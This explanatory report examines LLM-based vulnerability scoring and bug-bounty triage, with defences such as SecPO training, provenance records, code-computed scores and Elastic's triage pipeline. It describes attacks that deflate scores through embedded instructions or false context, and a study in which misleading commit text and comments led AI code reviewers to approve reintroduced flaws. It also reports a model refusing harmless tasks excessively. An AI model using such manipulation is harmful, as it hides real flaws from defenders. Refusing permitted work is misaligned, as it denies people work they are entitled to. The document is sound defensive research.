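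But an attacker who found the manipulation that succeeded in 96% of log summaries would use it every time, so the study's average of 26.6% would understate the attacker's success rate. To measure this risk, a tester should report the highest success rate for any manipulation, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* does for each defence. The highest of many results is often partly luck, so the tester should then repeat that manipulation on new records.

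The average matters more when someone will notice and correct mistakes, because the harm then depends on how many there are. If one mistake can do serious damage before anyone notices, the team needs to know how easily an attacker can cause that mistake.

### How much should the assessor decide alone?

| Use | What happens after a mistake | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to an analyst | The analyst can overrule it | Accuracy and direction of error at each severity level, on the company's own kind of text |
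| Automatic ranking | The flaw waits in the queue | The same, plus an adaptive test of deflation on High and Critical flaws |
| Automatic closure | Nobody looks at it again | The same, plus a check of the facts outside the description and a count of valid items closed by mistake |

When a tool only advises an analyst, average-case figures are mostly sufficient, provided the analyst actually reads the description. The assessor in the worked example rated three quarters of the neutral descriptions correctly, so it could be a useful second opinion. The team would also have to check its explanations, since a summary can mislead an analyst even when the score is right.

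Feng and colleagues suggest that the assessor list the possible values when a report doesn't settle a metric, and that a person review High and Critical ratings that depend on speculation, a change of Scope or missing information. This is a sensible precaution against inflation, but it doesn't protect against deflation, because a successfully deflated flaw gets a low rating and never reaches the reviewer.

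Human review is also slow. Wunder and colleagues found that a CVSS assessment takes about five minutes on average, so 10,000 records would take more than 830 hours. A busy team will be tempted to accept the assessor's ratings without reading the descriptions. If it does, the assessor is in effect ranking vulnerabilities automatically, and the team needs the evidence required for automatic ranking even if its policy still leaves the decision to an analyst.

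Automatic ranking requires both the average and the worst-case figure. The average shows whether the queue is better than the team's current one, which may be in order of the submitters' own scores. If it is much better, rejecting the assessor also leaves dangerous flaws waiting. The worst-case test shows who could exploit the new order. In the worked example, deflation succeeded on the first attempt for 35% of the Critical flaws. An assessor with that result might be acceptable for records that someone independent had written or checked, but it would be a poor basis for ranking records from vendors that gain from a lower score, particularly if the team fixes only the top of the list.

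Automatic closure needs much stronger evidence because it removes the chance that someone will reach the flaw later. Willison advises against deploying a system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. A team can reopen a closed record, but only if something prompts it to look. Suppose no attack succeeded in 120 trials and the team then let the assessor close records automatically. If 100 crafted records arrived each year, the test result would still be consistent with two or three wrongful closures a year, even if every attacker used only the kind of manipulation tested.

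Who gains from closing a report also matters. Bounty hunters want their reports to stay open, so an adversarial test that tries to make the assessor dismiss reports would miss the main danger, which is that the assessor dismisses valid reports from honest people. A team could get a reasonably good estimate of how often that happens from a few hundred reports that engineers had already checked.

A vendor or an intruder may want a CVE record or scanner finding closed, so the worst case is the first thing to consider. If the assessor sees only the description, passing any number of tests cannot justify closing these items automatically, because the description itself may be false. A vendor could falsely write that the vulnerable feature is off by default, and an assessor that understood the sentence perfectly would close the item.

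## Which safeguards help, and what do they leave open?

Most safeguards protect only one of four things: the model's task, the evidence, the score calculation or the final decision. A vendor that wants a flaw in its product to look minor can embed an instruction in the description that changes the model's task, or write a false statement that corrupts the evidence. Even if both fail, the model may miscalculate the score, or an analyst may trust a misleading summary.

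### Keeping instructions out of the data

To keep the model on task, a developer has to make it assess the description rather than obey instructions in it. Labels and warnings in the prompt are easy to add, but the log study showed that they are unreliable.

A more thorough approach is to train the model to follow only trusted instructions. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models this way, putting untrusted text in a separate kind of message that the surrounding software keeps apart from the developer's instructions. In an assessor, the scoring rules would go in the trusted part and the vulnerability description in the untrusted part.

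Each training example has a text x, a copy x′ with an embedded instruction, a good answer g that ignores the instruction and a bad answer b that follows it. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(g | x′) / r(g)) − log(π(b | x′) / r(b))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and r is the probability that a reference model gives it. σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The usual method takes r from the untrained model given x′, which is a poor standard because the embedded instruction already sways its answers. SecPO instead takes r from the untrained model given the clean text x.

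Suppose the untrained model favours the good answer by 99 to 1 on the clean text, but favours the bad one by 9 to 1 on the manipulated text. Training usually compares the model with the untrained model on the same manipulated text. A model that now rates both answers equally likely there has already improved its odds ninefold. SecPO instead compares it with the untrained model on the clean text, where the odds of the good answer are 99 times higher, so training pushes it much more strongly towards that answer.

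The training also used stronger attacks, in which another AI model had 240 attempts per example to find an instruction that worked. The table compares the result with Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defence of this type, on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

| Test | Attempts per case | No defence (%) | Meta-SecAlign (%) | SecPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections, single-step tasks | 6 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
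| Adaptive attack, single-step tasks | 800 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Adaptive attack, tasks with tools | 800 | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| Fixed injections, realistic tasks with tools | 1 | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all fixed injections on simple tasks but almost no adaptive ones. SecPO held up far better, and the model's average on six ordinary benchmarks hardly changed (88.9% before and 89.1% after). The 8.8% figure comes from seven of 80 cases, so the true rate could be from about 4% to 17%.

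None of these tests involved scoring vulnerabilities. The closest match is a group of 481 cases in which the embedded instruction concerned the same subject as the task. In one case, the model had to diagnose a patient and the instruction asked for a plausible wrong diagnosis, which is much like asking an assessor to rate a flaw Low. SecPO cut the success rate of these instructions from 58.8% to 12.3%.

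The training took seven hours on eight high-end GPUs, using attacks that the researchers had already generated for a smaller model. Many companies could afford that, but they can use the defence only if they run a model they can retrain. In one test, the defence raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which would hardly deter someone hoping for a large bounty.

Resistance to attacks can also make a model refuse harmless work. On a test of 60 ordinary tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 42 and GPT-5.5 completed 50. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to excessive refusals by Opus. If a risk-assessment tool refused to assess a vulnerability, the effect could be the same as giving it a low score.

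Bug reports are a difficult case because the steps to reproduce a flaw are instructions. An assessor has to read "log in as an administrator" as evidence about Privileges Required without trying to do it. Chen and colleagues trained their model to ignore embedded instructions. They consider using such text as data a separate goal, which may need different training examples.

This kind of training does not protect against slanted wording or false context. Chen and colleagues warn that a false bug report could lead an AI agent to do what an attacker wants, even if the report contains no instructions.

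### Who supplied the evidence, and who checked it?

Provenance is a record of who supplied each piece of information and whether anyone checked it. For the file-sharing server from the first section, it might look like this:

| Statement | Supplied by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| A malformed request can make the server run code | Researcher | Vendor's engineers |
| The attacker must already be on the machine with administrator rights | Vendor | Nobody |

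An assessor with this record could treat Attack Vector and Privileges Required as undetermined and report a range from 6.7 to 9.8. If the team queued the flaw at 9.8 until someone checked those two values, the vendor would gain nothing from the lie. But most CVE records consist of unchecked statements, so this rule would push many minor flaws to the top of the list. A team could limit the rule to statements that lower the score and come from someone who benefits from a lower score.

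Provenance would also have helped with the fake SQLite record, because it would have shown that three databases all relied on one GitHub account. But provenance doesn't show whether a statement is true, since a respected vendor can be wrong and an anonymous researcher can be right. Pandey and Bhujang recommend preserving provenance and making the model cite the field that supports any verdict that a vulnerability is harmless, but they tested neither measure.

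A stronger safeguard is to compare the description with the software. JFrog's researchers exposed the SQLite record partly by finding that a function it named did not exist in the affected version. This check works against fabricated flaws and many false claims, and can supply facts a report leaves out, such as which programs call a faulty function. It requires the source code of the right version and the skill to interpret it. A company that buys closed software usually has neither the code nor permission to inspect it.

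If the code isn't available, a team may still be able to reproduce the flaw on an isolated machine. A successful reproduction shows that the flaw exists and what access the attacker needed. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the tester may have used the wrong version or settings. Reproduction also does little to correct a description that understates the damage. If a vendor reports only a crash when the flaw also allows code execution, the tester will see the crash and may stop there.

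### Removing the author's text

Giving an AI reviewer access to the code doesn't help much if the text submitted with a change can lead it to drop its findings. Alexopoulos and colleagues took 33 known flaws from 20 projects and wrote changes that undid the fixes. They submitted each change in an isolated copy of the project to the AI reviewer that the project used, either Claude Code or CodeRabbit, both of which could inspect the code. When a reviewer rejected a change, the researchers had a model revise the accompanying text, up to ten times.

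They then removed different parts of that text and ran the reviews again. The table shows how many harmful changes each reviewer still approved.

| Text the reviewer received | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with no argument | 1 | 3 |
| Misleading text, after revision | 17 | 15 |
| Same, without the description | 5 | 11 |
| Same, without the description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
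| Same, without the description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| Same, without all three | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description alone restored detection in 16 of the 32 affected cases. Also removing the commit message (a short note attached to the change) and the code comments restored it in 12 more. The reviewers had approved the remaining four even with plain text, so removal fixed every case in which the misleading text had caused the missed detection.

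CodeRabbit missed one more flaw when either the commit message or the comments were left in. Comments can also defeat a check of the source code. In one case, CodeRabbit searched for a protective function, found its name in a comment that the attacker had written, and withdrew its objection. A reliable check has to examine what the code does, not just search for a name.

Removing explanations also deprives the reviewer of honest ones. All 33 changes in the experiment were harmful, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer would raise false alarms about legitimate changes when their explanations are removed.

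The method worked because the code remained after the text was removed. If a developer removed the description from a CVE record, the assessor would have little except an identifier and a product name. Its rating could only be a guess based on similar flaws or a published score it had memorized.

The developer could remove parts of the description, such as the claimed severity and any speculation about impact, which should reduce the effect of slanted wording. False context is harder to remove because it often concerns the facts the assessor needs. It is a little easier to handle in bounty reports, since the team can try to reproduce the flaw and score what it observes.

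### A form that separates claims from observations

Feng and colleagues propose reorganising a report instead of shortening it. Their form has separate fields for what the attacker gains, what the test showed and what the reporter merely claims. The table shows this form filled in for the photo gallery flaw from the second section.

| Field | Photo gallery example | Metrics it informs |
|---|---|---|
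| Component and the authority it runs under | The gallery program, under its own server account | Scope |
| Entry point and who controls the input | The import page, reached over the network | Attack Vector, Privileges Required |
| Preconditions | An administrator account | Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, User Interaction |
| Capability the attacker gains | Crashing the gallery | The three impact metrics |
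| Effect the test showed | The gallery went offline for a few seconds | The three impact metrics |
| Consequences the reporter claims | Possible code execution | None |
| Facts the report doesn't establish | Whether the crash corrupts memory | Any |
| Summary of the evidence, without exploit code | The program stopped while reading the image | None |

The form keeps the speculation about code execution but excludes it from the score, which should therefore stay at 2.7. The model can also use the form to record which facts are missing instead of assuming the worst.

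Feng and colleagues tried the form on only four reports. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 6.1 to 4.2 for the report on the e-mail flaw. For a report on a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, the score fell from 9.1 to 7.5 because the reporter had claimed but not shown a loss of availability.

Other results suggest that the form, which is meant to prevent inflated scores, can push scores too low and could therefore make deflation easier. Opus's score for the code injection flaw fell from 9.8 to 7.8, well below both published scores. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the file-overwriting flaw only 4.0 because it scored the harmless file created in the test instead of the attacker's ability to overwrite other files.

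In the study, a model filled in the form from the original report. The e-mail flaw's scores of 4.2 and 2.4 came from two different wordings. If reporters fill in the form themselves, they have another opportunity to exaggerate. In the gallery example, a reporter could raise the score from 2.7 to 7.2 by entering "running code on the server" as the capability gained.

### Let code calculate the score

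The calculation is the easiest part to protect. The model should choose the metric values, and ordinary code should compute the score from them, which prevents calculation errors by the model. Feng and colleagues found that both DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B gave 9.8 for a vector whose correct score is 10.0. DeepSeek-R1 relied on a memorized value from an official calculator, and Llama used a made-up weight for Scope.

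Calculating the score in code also defeats embedded instructions to return a particular score, such as 3.9, if the software ignores any score that the model writes. The attacker has to change the metric values instead, and an analyst can compare each value with the description. But if the model bases a metric value on a false claim about administrator rights, the code will still calculate the wrong score.

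Code can also show how much a missing detail affects the score. If a report doesn't establish what kind of account an attacker needs to exploit the gallery flaw, the score could be 5.3 (no account), 4.3 (an ordinary account) or 2.7 (an administrator account). The team can then apply its own rule for such cases instead of letting the author's omission determine the score.

### Elastic's triage system

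*Agents vs. agents*, an August 2026 post by the search and security software company Elastic, describes a working system that combines several of these safeguards. Elastic's bounty programme received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report.

1. HackerOne's own AI tool filters new reports, and only those it marks for validation reach Elastic's system.
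2. Claude analyses each report in eight stages. It summarises the claim, checks whether the behaviour is a real flaw, works out who could realistically exploit it and confirms that it affects a supported product. It then chooses a CVSS score, judges whether the flaw can be reproduced, makes a recommendation and reviews its own reasoning.
3. A separate Claude process scores the report before it sees the first analysis, then looks for mistakes in that analysis. If it fundamentally disagrees, the system stops and sends the report to an engineer.
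4. If the analysis recommends reproduction, a separate virtual machine runs the reporter's steps in a test copy of the product.
5. An engineer reads the results and makes the final decision.

The second review addresses slanted wording. In early versions, more than 30% of analyses repeated the report's language without independent verification. The reviewer also checks whether the score matches the severity the reporter claimed. In Elastic's tests, the second review caught problems such as inflated scores in roughly 15% of cases.

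But both processes use Claude and read the same report, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead the other. The study of more than 31,000 CVE records described in the first section found that even models from different companies often made the same mistakes. An independent second score helps most with errors that vary from run to run, and less with a false statement that both processes have to rely on.

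Elastic confirms about half of the findings it tries to reproduce. The others often fail because the reporter used an old version or because the supposed flaw is expected behaviour. The reproduction steps come from a stranger, so they run for at most five minutes in a container with limited memory and no internet access. The machine deletes itself after 30 minutes. Each reproduction attempt costs about $0.80 to $4.90, compared with $0.50 to $1.15 for the analysis.

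Even here, a model interprets the result, and the reporter who wrote the steps can influence some of the output the model reads. A careful check should therefore also measure the effect from outside the reporter's script.

### The threat model and the 85% figure

Elastic considers the most likely attack to be instructions embedded in a report, because anyone can submit a report. Its threat model also covers stolen credentials, reports designed to change the system's judgement over time, malicious packages, and attempts to waste computing resources or escape the test environment.

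The main defence in Elastic's system is to limit what a manipulated model can do. Claude can't reply to a reporter, approve a bounty or open a public ticket. It writes its results to storage, and other software posts them as a comment that only Elastic's staff can see. The password for HackerOne never reaches the machine that runs the model.

This protects well against instructions to take an action, but much less well against instructions that change the assessment, because the misleading result still reaches the engineer. The threat model doesn't list plain false statements as a separate attack. The second review and reproduction may catch some of them, but Elastic doesn't report an attack success rate for embedded instructions or false statements.

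In the main result, the system agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports. This is useful evidence about its performance on ordinary reports, but it doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because nobody wrote those reports to mislead this system.

The agreement rate also counts past human decisions as correct. Elastic acknowledges that a report's framing can bias people as well as AI. If a dramatic report misled both the engineer and the model, the rate would count their shared mistake as a success.

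The 85% agreement rate should also be compared with a baseline. Elastic's system rejects roughly 70% of reports during analysis. If engineers had rejected the same share of the 764 reports, a program that rejected every report would agree with them about 70% of the time, and the system would improve on that by about 15 points.

The 15% disagreement amounts to about 115 reports, and Elastic doesn't say how many were valid reports that the system would have rejected. It did find that its rules had made the system too strict about cross-site scripting, a common website flaw, so it missed valid reports. Elastic also tuned its rules on its full collection of more than 3,300 past reports and doesn't say whether it kept the 764 separate, so performance on new reports may be lower. It plans to publish results from live use once it has enough data.

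### What human review adds

Elastic argues that because a person reviews every report, the system's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety". This is true only if the reviewer would notice the system's mistakes.

A good reviewer can question the reporter, call the vendor or recognise that a feature doesn't work as described, which an AI assessor often can't do. A Fedora maintainer dismissed two of the fake SQLite records after reading the code and trying to reproduce a flaw. An engineer who reads only the AI's summary adds much less. Elastic wants its analysis to let an engineer decide in minutes, which saves a lot of time but makes the decision depend more on the summary.

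Human review may catch more errors when engineers examine the original evidence rather than only the summaries, which the log study showed can be easy to manipulate. Suppose 100 crafted reports mislead an assessor 20 times. Four errors remain if engineers catch 80% of them by examining the evidence, compared with 16 if they catch only 20% by reading the summaries.

Excessive trust in a tool's advice, which researchers call *automation bias*, can lead people to accept a wrong answer or overlook a problem the tool didn't flag. The second error matters more for flaws the tool has rated too low, which reviewers seldom look into anyway.

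The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Checking a vulnerability takes far more effort than accepting a score, so the same problem could easily arise in triage.

Experts are susceptible to wrong AI advice too, though perhaps less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw advice from an AI tool. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice. In 29 others, they corrected a mistake after correct advice. Some of the 560 assessments came with correct advice, so the rate among those with wrong advice was higher than 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

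Some evidence also suggests that automation bias is a smaller problem in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it involved experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the others used online workers with little reason to check the advice. Security engineers may therefore be more careful than the general results suggest, but none of the reviewed studies involved summaries that an attacker had manipulated.

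The way a team presents the assessment can reduce over-reliance on it. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces it. An engineer could therefore choose the main metric values first, then see the assessor's values next to the sentences that support them. This would take longer, so a team might reserve it for decisions that could leave a serious flaw unpatched. It wouldn't expose a false sentence in the vulnerability description, because the engineer and the model would both be relying on that sentence.

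A team could measure the effect of AI advice on its own analysts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which 167 security analysts each sorted 25 suspicious e-mails. One group saw the AI's verdicts and reasons. Another received the e-mails in the same AI-chosen order with no mention of AI, and a third received them in random order. This separates the effect of the advice from that of the order. For vulnerability assessment, the team would also need to include some summaries that a crafted description had made misleading.

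Reviewing a random sample of low ratings takes less work, but it is likely to miss rare attacks. Suppose an assessor gives 9,000 flaws a low rating, and attackers have deliberately lowered 15 of those ratings. A 2% sample contains 180 flaws and would take 15 hours to review at five minutes each. It has about a 26% chance of including at least one of the 15, and the reviewer would still need evidence beyond the description to recognise it.

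Provenance can make the sample more useful. If 300 of the 9,000 ratings depend on vendors' unchecked statements about their own products, and all 15 deflated flaws are among them, a random sample of 180 from those 300 would include nine of the deflated flaws on average. Checking the vendors' claims against the software would take more than five minutes per flaw, so the team would need more time or a smaller sample.
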